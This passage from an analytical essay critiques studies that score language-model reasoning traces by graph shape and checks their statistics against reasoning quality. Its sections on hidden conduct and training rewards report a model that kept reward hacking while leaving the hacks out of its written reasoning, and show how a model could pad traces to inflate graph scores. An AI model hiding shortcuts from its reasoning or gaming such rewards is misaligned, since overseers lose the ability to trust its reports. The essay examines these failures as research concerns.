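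Ratios to the null average are risky, since van Wijk and colleagues found that dividing by random-graph values can increase the effect of network size. Reporting the percentile of each real trace among, say, 1,000 shuffles of itself avoids the division. But percentiles also depend on length, because a slight tendency is easier to detect in a long trace. Two models with the same tendency could therefore have different shares of "significant" traces if one writes longer traces. Among 30 traces with no real pattern, one or two should fall below the 5% level by chance.

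The shuffles and simulations require only the cluster sequences and the distances between cluster centres. Anyone who has built the graphs already has both, so there is no need to run the language model again.

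## Testing the numbers against reasoning quality

A trace's graph can look unusual compared with every null model even when the trace reaches the wrong answer. To connect graph measures to good reasoning, researchers need to judge each trace without reference to its graph. They also need correct and incorrect traces from the same model on the same problem, which neither of the two main published tests provides.

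### Comparing traces of the same problem

The researcher first has to choose one of the four senses of reasoning quality and record it for every trace. Economy is hard to test because its usual measure, how much the model writes after it could already have answered, depends largely on the trace's length. Controlling for length would therefore remove most of the variation the researcher wants to predict.

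Suppose the criterion is a correct answer, and the researcher draws 20 traces from one model for each of 200 problems. A suitable regression is

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = a_i + b\log T_{ij} + c\,g_{ij},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that trace *j* of problem *i* is right, $T_{ij}$ is its number of steps and $g_{ij}$ is its graph index. Each problem has its own constant, $a_i$, which absorbs its difficulty and topic. The researcher fits the equation without the index first, then adds it. If *c* is clearly different from zero, the index carries information that length and difficulty don't. Problems that the model always solves or always fails contribute nothing, because they offer no right trace to compare with a wrong one, so the problems should be of middling difficulty for that model.

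*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) used a similar design to compare how long people and models work on a problem. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the models' wrong traces were about 2.2 times as long as their correct ones. Among traces of the same puzzle, wrong ones were only about 26% longer. Most of the raw gap therefore came from hard puzzles, which produce both long traces and wrong answers.

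When people solved puzzles, their successful and failed attempts took about the same time overall, but on any one puzzle the successful attempts took longer. Easy puzzles are quick and usually end in success, which cancelled out the benefit of persisting in the overall comparison. Pooling easy and hard problems could similarly hide a real correlation between a graph index and reasoning quality, or create a false one.

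Wang then asked whether the wording of right and wrong traces differs at equal length, using a regression of the form

$$\text{feature} = \beta\,\text{correct} + \lambda\log w + \text{model} + \text{puzzle},$$

where *w* is the number of words and the last two terms allow for each model's habits and each puzzle's difficulty. Wrong H-ARC traces contained 0.43 more hedges, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters. On Cortes, a test of reasoning about relations, wrong traces repeated more of their own five-word phrases, by 7.4 percentage points.

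A graph index could replace the hedge count in this equation without any other change. Steps that reuse the same wording should often fall into the same cluster, so the results suggest that traces with more returns could end in wrong answers more often than other traces of equal length, at least on tasks like Cortes. The evidence there is thin because each model made only five to eight errors.

The study has one answer per model and puzzle, so it compares different models on the same puzzle, not repeated attempts by one model. The Cortes results show how much the comparison group can matter. Correct traces were longer than wrong ones when Wang estimated each item's difficulty from the models alone, but shorter when the estimate also included the much larger human sample. Drawing repeated traces from one model avoids having to choose between such estimates.

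To test whether extra steps cause better answers, Wang proposes a version of the stop-or-continue experiment that randomly assigns token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same item. Such experiments are needed because, as Wang reports, Vankov and colleagues found that increasing models' reasoning effort barely changed accuracy on five of six tasks.

### Unseen problems and unseen models

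An index with a significant coefficient may still predict poorly on new data, particularly if the researcher chose the layer, the number of clusters and the index after looking at the results. The researcher can address this by making those choices on one set of problems and testing them on another. All traces of a problem must stay in the same set, because otherwise a flexible predictor can learn to identify the problem and estimate its difficulty.

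A ranking test works without the constant $a_i$, which is unknown for a new problem. The researcher checks which of two traces of the same problem, one right and one wrong, has the better score. An index that picks the right trace 50% of the time is useless, and one that picks it 60% of the time is worth having only if a rule that takes less computation does worse. Choosing the shorter trace is a strong baseline, since Muennighoff and colleagues found that shorter traces by their s1 model were more often right. If the aim is to choose a final answer, another baseline is to take the most common answer among the 20 traces, which requires no graph.

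Testing on a new model is harder when the clusters come from hidden states, because the clusters don't carry over. A researcher can still reuse the procedure by fixing the relative depth of the layer, the number of clusters and the direction of the expected effect, then testing them on a model that wasn't used to choose them. If more cycles go with better answers in one model and worse answers in the next, the index can't serve as a general measure of quality.

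### Alignment with expert solutions

*The Shape of Reasoning*, which Tan, Lee and colleagues posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026, is the most direct published test of these indices on individual traces. Eight models each solved the 180 AIME problems from 2020 to 2025 once. The team split the models' traces, along with expert solutions from a competition mathematics website, into steps and used a text-embedding model to turn each step into a vector.

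Tan and colleagues scored each trace with an algorithm that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It pairs the model's steps with the expert's in order, skipping steps where necessary, and the score is the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They then used two sets of measures to predict this score. One contained six graph measures modelled on those of Minegishi and colleagues, including loops, diameter and the small-world index. The other came from topological data analysis, which describes the shape of a cloud of points.

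The six invented vectors from the K-means example, 1, 2, 9, 10, 4 and 5, show how that works. Each point starts as its own group. As a distance limit gradually rises, two groups merge once their nearest points are within it. At a limit of 1 there are three pairs. At 2, the pair 1–2 merges with 4–5, and at 4 all six points form one group. With more than one number per step, rings can also form. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of 1 make a ring at a limit of 1, and the ring fills in at 1.41, when the diagonals connect. Topological features record when groups merge, how many rings appear and how long they last.

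The table gives the share of variance in alignment that each set explained. The figure in brackets is adjusted for the number of predictors.

| Model | Graph measures | Topological features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% (2.1%) | 27.3% (15.4%) | 31.2% (16.7%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% (5.6%) | 18.1% (4.8%) | 23.3% (7.3%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.4% (−0.4%) | 16.3% (2.7%) | 16.7% (−0.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 4.7% (1.4%) | 21.0% (8.2%) | 22.6% (6.3%) |
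| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 5.7% (2.4%) | 19.0% (5.9%) | 22.6% (6.4%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 5.8% (2.5%) | 24.9% (12.7%) | 30.0% (15.3%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8.1% (4.9%) | 29.6% (18.2%) | 32.7% (18.6%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.1% (7.0%) | 32.7% (21.8%) | 36.8% (23.6%) |
| Average | 6.4% (3.2%) | 23.6% (11.2%) | 27.0% (11.8%) |

The unadjusted averages exaggerate the difference. About 25 of the 28 topological features are not redundant, and 25 columns of random numbers would explain about 14% of the variance in 180 traces by chance, while six columns would explain about 3%. After adjustment, the topological features' lead shrinks from 17 percentage points to eight, although they still lead for seven of the eight models.

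Tan and colleagues fitted and scored the regressions on the same traces. With 180 traces, an ordinary regression beats guessing the average on new problems only if the true fit exceeds roughly 14% for 25 predictors, or 3.4% for six. If the adjusted figures are good estimates of the true fit, both sets of predictors fall short on average, and each exceeds its threshold for only three models. A method that penalises large coefficients might do better, but someone would have to test it on held-out problems.

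Adding the graph measures to the topological features raised the average adjusted fit from 11.2% to 11.8%. The paper reports a 3.4% fall because it averages the percentage changes for the eight models. For Qwen3-235B, the fit dropped from 2.7% to just below zero, a 104% fall that outweighs the gains for other models. The graph measures therefore seem to improve the fit slightly, but too little to be useful.

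The regressions do not control for trace length. The topological set includes length because every step starts as a separate group, which makes the initial number of groups equal to the number of steps. The graph set has no such count, so trace length could explain some of the topological set's advantage. A regression on the number of steps alone would show how much.

Length also affects the graph measures through the clustering. Tan and colleagues clustered each trace separately, using at most 200 clusters and never more clusters than steps. In a trace of 200 steps or fewer, every step can therefore have its own cluster, and the path never returns to a cluster unless the model repeats a step almost exactly. Without a return, the graph is a straight line and four of the six graph measures are zero, so a loop mostly indicates a very long or repetitive trace. Across all 1,440 traces, those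 with a loop scored 0.022 lower on alignment, where the average is about 0.43. Given what a loop indicates here, this difference is weak evidence against the idea that cycles are good.

It is therefore a weak test of the hidden-state graphs, which share 200 clusters across a whole set of questions. It isn't strong support for topology as a description of reasoning either, because the topological features ignore the order of the steps. Shuffling a trace so that the conclusion came first would leave all of them unchanged. Tan and colleagues suggest that good traces keep a coherent main line, make short checks and avoid large late detours. "Late" here refers to the distance at which points connect, not to position in the trace. They also caution that their features depend on the embedding and may not correspond to literal detours.

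### What alignment measures

The predictors and the alignment score use the same embedding model and distance measure. Suppose one trace consists of full sentences and another of bare equations. The embedding model will probably place the sentences closer to an expert's prose, and the two sets of embedded steps will also differ in shape. Shape would then predict alignment even if both traces contained the same mathematics. Psychologists have the same problem when one questionnaire supplies both the predictor and the outcome. Using different embedding models for the features and the alignment score would reduce the problem, and using human judgements of the steps as the outcome would be better still.

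Alignment is also an imperfect measure of validity. Tan and colleagues include several expert solutions to allow for different approaches, but a valid method that none of the experts used will score low. An invalid trace can score high, because "12 ÷ 3 = 5" and "12 ÷ 3 = 4" have almost the same wording and probably similar vectors. Steps that the alignment skips don't reduce the average similarity, so a trace can include a long unsound passage without lowering its score. And since the expert solutions are public, a model trained on them may align well because it has memorized them.

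The existing data could still support a better analysis. Eight models tried each problem, so a researcher could start a regression with a constant for each problem and each model, then add the number of steps, and only then add the graph measures, as in Wang's regressions. AIME answers are whole numbers, so the researcher could easily repeat the analysis with correctness as the outcome. If high alignment scores didn't go with correct answers, it would be hard to interpret them as a sign of good reasoning.

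### Three models and three prompts

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, report much larger correlations, but between averages. They split traces at blank lines and had a language model merge neighbouring pieces into steps. The language model also judged which steps support or contradict later ones, so the edges are inferred logical relations and not succession. They computed three main measures:

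- Exploration density is the number of edges divided by n(n − 1), where n is the number of steps.
- The branching ratio is the share of steps with more than one outgoing edge.
- The convergence ratio is the share of steps with more than one incoming edge.

The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, rewritten so that models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Three models answered with no worked examples in the prompt, with concise examples written by people, or with long explanatory examples written by a reasoning model:

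| Model | Examples in prompt | Accuracy | Density | Branching | Convergence | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B (distilled) | None | 44.5% | 0.117 | 0.564 | 0.676 | 11.6 |
| | Concise | 41.2% | 0.065 | 0.252 | 0.426 | 8.6 |
| | Explanatory | 32.7% | 0.057 | 0.238 | 0.392 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-14B (distilled) | None | 51.8% | 0.122 | 0.612 | 0.719 | 15.8 |
| | Concise | 48.5% | 0.069 | 0.264 | 0.453 | 12.2 |
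| | Explanatory | 45.3% | 0.061 | 0.243 | 0.420 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 56.2% | 0.188 | 0.835 | 0.760 | 19.0 |
| | Concise | 53.7% | 0.110 | 0.529 | 0.634 | 15.6 |
| | Explanatory | 50.1% | 0.069 | 0.283 | 0.449 | 18.0 |

Xiong and colleagues report correlations with accuracy of 0.68 for density, 0.67 for branching and 0.68 for convergence. Correlating the nine rows reproduces these figures, so each data point is a combination of model and prompt, not a single trace. With nine independent observations, a correlation of 0.68 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.93. These nine are not independent, because they come from three models tested with the same three kinds of prompt.

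The average number of steps correlates with accuracy at 0.80, a stronger correlation than any of the three graph measures has. But this comes mostly from differences between models, because the more accurate models also write more steps. Subtracting each model's average from its three rows leaves a correlation of 0.17 for steps and 0.76 for density. In the graph measures' favour, all three also rank the prompts in the same order as accuracy in every model, while the number of steps does not.

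The usual effect of size doesn't explain this either. A straight chain of n steps has a density of 1/n, so longer chains are less dense, but the prompts without examples gave both more steps and denser graphs. Length in tokens could still play a part, because a step with more text has more chances to support several later ones. In a related test, Xiong and colleagues found that examples made traces much shorter in tokens.

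The researchers chose the prompts, so the changes in prompt probably caused the changes in both accuracy and shape, but this doesn't show that the change in shape caused the change in accuracy. They explain the results by saying that models copy the structure of the examples and so explore less. However, the explanatory examples contained extensive exploration and checking, and they produced the least branching in all three models. If the models had copied that structure, their graphs should have branched more. Something else about long examples, such as the amount of text the model has to read first, may have both hurt accuracy and simplified the graphs.

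None of this shows that the better of two traces has more branches. Comparing right and wrong traces within each row of the table would be a much stronger test and would need only the study's existing graphs.

### Right answers, invalid steps and hidden conduct

Even a graph index that predicted correct answers perfectly could miss invalid reasoning. In *Boule or Baguette*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned models to prove either a statement in propositional logic or its negation, then label the statement true or false. They replayed the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and found that some correct labels followed invalid proofs. Yeadon and colleagues also found correct answers after invalid reasoning in physics, but needed physicists to locate the errors.

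Formal proofs would be good for testing graph indices. Each proof alternates between commands and proof states, the lists of what remains to be proved, so the states could serve as nodes without clustering. The training proofs also include searches that fail and backtrack. A researcher could check whether a return in the graph corresponds to real backtracking and whether traces with more returns are more often valid. The results might not transfer directly to ordinary prose, because Tong and colleagues trained their models to imitate proofs rather than to develop their own style of reasoning.

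Faithfulness is a harder criterion because a trace can leave out what a researcher is looking for. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

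Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the written reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. That run was small and not part of any production model, but the comparison makes it likely that the penalty made the model mention its hacking less.

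Someone who read only the traces would have concluded that the model was hacking less. A graph of the text could mislead in the same way. If steps that discuss a shortcut form a cluster, the trace no longer visits that cluster once the model stops mentioning shortcuts, so the graph changes even though the model's behavior has not improved. Losing the cluster might also remove a cycle or reduce the diameter, which a researcher could interpret as more economical reasoning.

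Hidden states might do better, since they can contain information that the model doesn't write down. But averaging them over a line and sorting them into 200 clusters discards most of that information, and what remains may not include the hack. Researchers could check this with a cue test, comparing traces in which a model silently follows a cue with traces of similar length, on the same question, in which it admits to following the cue. If no index separates the two groups, the graphs don't measure this kind of faithfulness.

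### Graph scores as training rewards

Tan and colleagues suggest that topological features could guide reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs with high rewards. Minegishi and colleagues propose a milder use, in which developers choose training data with the help of graph diameter. The *SARL* method already rewards models for the shape of their graphs. In all of these cases, the score no longer just describes traces, because training or selection favours those that score well for any reason.

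The formulas make it easy to see how a model could raise its scores without reasoning better. Suppose a model that follows the seven-step path A B C A D E F, with every edge of length 1, adds three filler steps after its return to A: "Let me look at this differently", "Is there another way?" and a restatement of the problem. If the first two fall into new clusters and the third falls into A, the path becomes A B C A G H A D E F. The added loop contains no mathematics, but the scores improve:

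| Path | Cycle count | Diameter | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C A D E F | 1 | 5 | 1.36 |
| A B C A G H A D E F | 2 | 5 | 1.94 |

A reward for cycles would be even easier to exploit, because a model could raise the count indefinitely by repeating one loop. A reward for diameter would favour moves to distant clusters, and a model might make such moves by changing the subject or the language. If the reward used the model's own hidden states, training could also increase the raw diameter by spreading those states further apart, without changing the text. Using a separate embedding model that stays fixed during training, as *SARL* does, prevents that, but the model being trained could still add filler.

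Models already have considerable control over what they write. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the relevant benchmark did not exist. Before using a graph score as a reward, a developer could ask a model to write traces with more returns or more varied steps. If the score rises while accuracy stays the same, training on the score will probably also raise it without improving accuracy.

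Adding a reward for correct answers helps, but not in every case. Some common training methods compare each trace with other traces for the same question. When all of them are right, or all are wrong, they all get the same reward for correctness, so the graph score determines which ones the model learns from. On very hard questions, where every trace may be wrong, the model would then learn to produce wrong answers with higher graph scores.

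Training on a graph score could still be a useful experiment, much like Cronbach and Meehl's example of coaching pupils for a test. One copy of a model would receive rewards only for correct answers, and a second would also receive the graph reward. A third would receive a reward for length, set so that its traces were about as long as the second copy's. A fourth would receive a graph reward based on randomly assigned clusters. If the second copy did better than all the others on new problems, the shape of the graph would probably be helping. If it did no better than the third, length would be enough to explain any improvement.

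The developer should judge these models with measures that were not part of the reward, including checks of individual steps and checks for shortcuts the model used but didn't mention. Google's training run is a reason to take the check for shortcuts seriously. A graph reward might have a weaker effect than Google's penalty, because it would act on the arrangement of the steps rather than on particular content. But it would still put pressure on the written reasoning, and a model trained to produce reasoning of a certain shape may be less likely to report what it is doing.

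## Graphs whose edges stand for logical dependence

If cycles and diameters are hard to interpret because succession graphs record only the order of the steps, dependency graphs should be easier to interpret. Several research groups have built them, and most, unlike the hidden-state study, tested them on individual traces.

### How a language model extracts the edges

Researchers usually ask a language model to identify the dependencies. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a whole trace and asked for a graph in Graphviz, a text format for drawing graphs. They told it to draw an edge from A to B if B actually uses information from A. Banfi and colleagues instead showed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, two steps at a time. It labelled each pair as inference, background information, observation, meta-reflection (planning or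 checking), repetition or unrelated, and rated the strength of the link from 0 to 10.

The wording of the prompt affects which edges appear. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) prompts for a minimal list of each step's dependencies, meaning that removing any one would leave the step unsupported. If a model reaches a total by two independent methods and then states it, either method is enough to support the statement. A minimal list therefore includes only one, and the other seems to contribute nothing.

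The extracting model also makes mistakes. Banfi and colleagues compared Llama's labels for 95 pairs of steps with the majority view of an author, an outside participant and a Claude model, and found 85.3% agreement. The reviewers saw a relation in 3 of the 19 pairs that Llama had called unrelated. The average trace in their GPQA data has 62 steps, which make 1,891 pairs. If Llama called 1,000 of those pairs unrelated, the graph would lack about 160 edges at that rate, though 19 pairs are too few for a reliable estimate. Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 of the deductions in their puzzle graphs by hand and found 151 fully correct. Most of the errors were missing premises, so extracted graphs may well have too few edges. Missing edges can lengthen paths and make useful steps look unused.

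Some disagreements between annotators have no clear answer. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), human annotators most often disagreed about whether a step was reasoning or something else. For example, one annotator labelled a proposal to use the midpoint formula as reasoning, and another labelled it as planning.

### The failed-step fraction

Feng and colleagues tested ten models on 300 competition maths questions and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, with 16 traces per question from each model. Claude drew a graph of each trace, colouring steps blue if they succeeded and pink if they belonged to a failed attempt. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps coloured pink. In the example about Joy's reading speed, Claude would probably colour the first, mistaken division pink. A trace with this correction, which adds a cycle to the succession graph, would therefore also have a higher failed-step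 fraction.

To control for difficulty, the team subtracted each question's average from the values for its traces before computing correlations. Traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often right in all ten models and on both sets of questions. Shorter traces and traces that spent a smaller share of their text on review (rereading, checking or undoing earlier work) were also more often right in most models, but these patterns were less consistent. Claude's maths traces, for instance, were more often right when they contained more review.

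This design is much better than a comparison between models, but Feng and colleagues tested each measure separately, so the correlations don't show how much the failed-step fraction adds once length is known. For nine of the models, the 16 traces also came from four settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. Differences between the settings could have contributed to the correlations. Those differences can't explain the result for Claude, whose traces all used one setting.

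The team then used each measure to choose an answer from 64 traces that each model wrote per problem on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. Picking the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction was more accurate than picking at random for every model on both tests, by roughly 5 to 13 points on AIME 2025. It also generally did better than picking the shortest trace or the one with the least review. Claude 3.7, which drew the graphs, didn't have the answers and was the weakest of the tested models at maths, so it probably wasn't just solving the problems itself. The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to pick the most common answer among the 64.

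Feng and colleagues call this causal evidence, but it supports only the claim that the failed-step fraction helps predict which finished trace is right. Choosing a trace doesn't change it, so the result doesn't show whether lowering the fraction would make a trace more likely to be right.

The number of pink steps also doesn't depend on the graph's edges, so the result is weak evidence for graphs as such. The predictive information comes from Claude's judgement that an attempt failed. Using this judgement to predict correctness isn't circular, because the label concerns whether the model abandoned an attempt, and a trace can end in a wrong answer without containing a failed step. But the label is a judgement about content, whereas cycles and diameter describe only the graph's shape. A fair comparison would be to have Claude read the trace and rate how likely the answer is to be right, without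 a graph.

### Deleting failed branches

The editing experiment is a real intervention, because it changes the text that a model reads. Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong traces by DeepSeek R1 and 160 by GPT-OSS-120B, cut each off after a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer:

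| Model | Failed branch | Kept | Deleted | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | First in the trace | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Last in the trace | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | First in the trace | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Last in the trace | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

A model that has gone wrong is therefore more likely to succeed if it restarts from a point before the failed branch than if it continues after that branch. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed attempts bias the reasoning that follows, even after the model backtracks.

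A more mundane explanation also fits: deleting any passage might help, because it lets the model choose again. All of these traces ended in wrong answers, so the later the model restarts in a trace, the more it keeps of whatever led to the error. Deleting equally long passages that contain no failed attempt could separate the two explanations. Editing traces that ended in right answers would also be useful, since a dead end may have helped the model in those cases.

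The summaries are a partial check because they record that an attempt failed but omit most of its text. For R1, summarizing helped nearly as much as deletion, which suggests that the long text caused the harm. For GPT-OSS-120B's first failed branch, summarizing gained only 1.5 of the 8.4 points gained by deletion, so the long text can't be the only cause.

These results are consistent with the benefit of budget forcing in the s1 experiments. Those experiments compare further checking, prompted by adding "Wait", with stopping, whereas the editing experiment compares text with and without a dead end. Removing a dead end can help a model even if backing out was the right choice once the model had reached it.

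### Predicting right answers from typed edges

CoT2Graph, the method developed by Banfi and colleagues, comes closer to testing shape alone. It merges steps that Llama labelled as repetitions, then passes the graph to a graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. The network's input includes each step's position and number of edges, and the type and strength of each edge, but none of the text. These are the results for predicting whether the distilled 7-billion-parameter model answered GPQA questions correctly:

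| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full graph | 70.5% |
| Averages of the node and edge features | 68.4% |
| Graph without edge types | 66.1% |
| Ordered steps and their features, without edges | 66.1% |
| Trace length | 65.9% |
| Size, density and degree summaries | 60.5% |

The full graph predicts 4.6 points better than length alone. Removing the edge types, while keeping the connections and their strengths, reduces that advantage to 0.2 points. This is the most direct evidence that the meaning of the edges matters more than the shape they form.

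The differences are imprecise. Each figure is an average over 11 splits of the same 545 traces, with 100 held out each time, and accuracy typically varied by two to five points between splits. Removing only the "inference" label lowered accuracy more (to 63.0%) than removing all the labels did, which makes little sense unless chance accounts for several points.

Accuracy can also look good because one outcome is more common. Banfi and colleagues therefore tested transfer between models using macro F1, a score that gives right and wrong traces equal weight. A network trained on traces from the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.0% on that model's traces but 50.0%, about the same as guessing, on traces from Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. A network trained on MiMo's own traces scored just 51.5% on them, despite an accuracy of 64.8%, so transfer isn't the only problem. The MiMo-trained network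 scored 60.7% on the distilled model's traces, almost as high as the network trained on them. Banfi and colleagues suggest that MiMo's traces have more varied structures, which are harder to classify but more useful for training.

The GPQA test compared traces of different questions, so the network may partly have learned to recognise hard ones. Banfi and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, by having the network choose among five traces of the same question. Its choice was right 54.5% of the time, against 43.2% for an average trace and 68.3% for a perfect chooser. Combining the network with a measure of the model's uncertainty raised this to 56.1%. The network alone beat the strongest method without a graph by 2.9 points. If the scores come from the 30% of the 600 questions that the team held out, that lead is about five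 questions. Again, the team did not compare the network with a majority vote.

A second network classified individual steps, using labels from GPT-5 Mini. It identified 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of hallucinated ones. "Hallucinated" here covers any error within a step, such as a miscalculation. The low figure is unsurprising, because a wrong division in the pens trace would leave every dependency in place. It may slightly exaggerate the failure, because networks tend to predict rare labels too seldom. Even so, these graphs provide much more information about whether a trace avoids redundant steps than about whether each step is true.

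### Trees and self-declared dependencies

CoT2Graph builds on LCoT2Tree, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* A language model condenses the trace into numbered main steps, matches each passage to one or more of them, and labels the passage as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying. A return to an earlier main step starts a new branch of the tree. Across five models and four sets of questions, a network that used the trees predicted correctness an average of 5.6 points better than length did. The gain ranged from almost nothing on some coding tests to 15 points on MMLU-Pro.

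Some of this gain may not come from the graph's shape. Each node includes the number of tokens written so far, which gives the network more detailed information about length than the length-only method has. The team also sampled several answers per problem and does not report keeping all answers to the same problem on one side of the split between training and test data, so the network could have learned to recognise particular problems.

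Unlike the other two teams, Jiang and colleagues compared their method with a majority vote. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model gave ten answers to each of a set of difficult maths problems. The answer the tree network scored highest was right 66.0% of the time, while the most common answer was right 80.4% of the time. Weighting the votes by the network's scores raised this to 82.5%. The percentages imply a test of 97 problems, so the weighting led to two more correct answers. It made no difference for another model, QwQ-32B.

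They also found that wrong traces often had too much or too little branching, so a rule that more branching is better cannot work. On maths questions, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model could be told apart from Grok 3 mini with 93% accuracy using the trees, compared with 61% using length. A structural difference between two models may therefore be mostly a difference in style.

In *DAG-Math*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025) prompted models to name the earlier steps that each new step relies on, so they didn't need a separate extractor. They call a solution logically closed if every step except the final answer is used by a later step, and count it as perfect reasoning if the answer is also right. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 52.4% of AIME 2025 problems correctly but reasoned perfectly in only 17.0% of attempts. Letting it think before writing the solution raised the figures to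 64.0% and 35.9%.

"Perfect" is a misleading name, because closure doesn't test whether the steps are true. A solution with two errors that cancel out could still count as perfect, while the pens trace would fail because no later step uses its check. Closure mainly measures economy, and it is strict for long solutions, where a single unused step is enough to fail.

Zhang and colleagues also found that wrong solutions had larger and sparser graphs. For GPT-4.1, wrong solutions averaged 18.4 steps and a density of 15.6%, against 15.9 steps and 17.5% for right ones. Both groups had about 1.2 edges per step, so the difference in density comes almost entirely from graph size. The wrong solutions may be longer just because the problems were harder.

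### Puzzles with checkable claims

Most of these studies judge traces by their final answers or by a language model's ratings of the steps. Berdoz and colleagues used logic puzzles, so a program could check the intermediate claims too. In Tents, for example, the player places tents beside trees on a grid, and the program can check a claim that a particular cell contains a tent. The benchmark has 21 kinds of puzzle, but the structural analysis covers only 85 solved Tents traces from three models, on grids from 4 × 4 to 7 × 7.

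They compared their efficiency score, which rewards reasoning that concentrates on few claims, with simpler measures as a predictor of claim accuracy, the share of checkable claims that were correct:

| Measure | Correlation with claim accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of claims | −0.67 |
| Tokens | −0.58 |
| Diameter | −0.33 |
| Depth (longest chain of dependencies) | −0.26 |
| Efficiency | +0.37 |

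Efficiency is the only one that correlates positively with accuracy, which Berdoz and colleagues attribute to its correction for size. But the number of claims is a much stronger predictor, and it correlates with efficiency at −0.42. Calculating from those three correlations, efficiency's correlation with accuracy drops to about 0.13 when the number of claims is held constant, which is indistinguishable from zero with 85 traces. Holding the number of tokens constant instead leaves the correlation at 0.37. Efficiency therefore helps predict accuracy beyond the length of the text, but perhaps not beyond the number of claims.

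Failed traces also had lower efficiency than solved traces on grids of the same sizes (0.055 against 0.127). However, there were only ten failed traces, and they averaged 256 claims against 168 for solved traces, so trace size could again be part of the reason.

The score also depends on which model extracts the claims. When Berdoz and colleagues tried six extractors, the average efficiency of Qwen3's traces ranged from 0.15 to 0.29, and was highest when Qwen3 itself was the extractor. They report a variation of only 1.9% between extractors and no bias towards a model's own traces, which is hard to reconcile with that range. However, DeepSeek V3.2's traces had the lowest efficiency under all six extractors, so rankings may be more reliable than the values.

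### Cycles, diameter and small-worldness in dependency graphs

Most dependency graphs can't contain cycles, because a step can depend only on earlier steps. The success of some of these graphs is therefore not evidence that cycles are a sign of good reasoning. CoT2Graph is an exception because it merges repeated steps, which can create cycles. Repetition accounted for none of the steps in the shortest third of GPQA traces and 19% in the longest third, so these cycles also depend heavily on length. Banfi and colleagues did not test whether traces with more cycles are more often right than others of the same length.

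The failed-step fraction also does not show whether cycles are bad, because cycles and failed steps can occur separately. A model that returns to a calculation and confirms it adds a cycle without a failed step, while one that abandons its method for an entirely new one can add failed steps without returning to any cluster.

The evidence on path length is mixed. Feng and colleagues measured the shortest path from the problem to the answer and found that, among traces of the same maths question, those with longer paths were more often right in nearly all models, though this relationship was weaker than the one for the failed-step fraction. Berdoz and colleagues found that larger diameters went with less accurate claims in all three models (correlations between −0.33 and −0.40). But they pooled grids of different sizes, and larger puzzles probably produce both longer chains and more mistakes.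 Feng and colleagues' comparison is better, but a long path in their graphs means that the answer rests on many successive inferences, not that the model explored widely, which is how Minegishi and colleagues interpret a large diameter in hidden-state space.

None of these studies reports a small-world index. Summaries of size, density and degree performed poorly in CoT2Graph, which is a reason to expect little from another whole-graph number, but those summaries did not include clustering or path length.

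The original method's weakness may lie in how it uses hidden states rather than in the hidden states themselves. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) trained small predictors, called probes, to recover dependencies between steps from a model's hidden states. The probes worked best in the middle layers, whereas the main results of Minegishi and colleagues come from a layer 90% of the way through the model. Pushing the hidden states towards the correct dependency structure also turned some wrong answers into right ones, which suggests that the model uses this information. A researcher could draw a graph's edges from such probes instead of from step order, then compare the graph diameters of right and wrong traces that answer the same question in the same number of steps.
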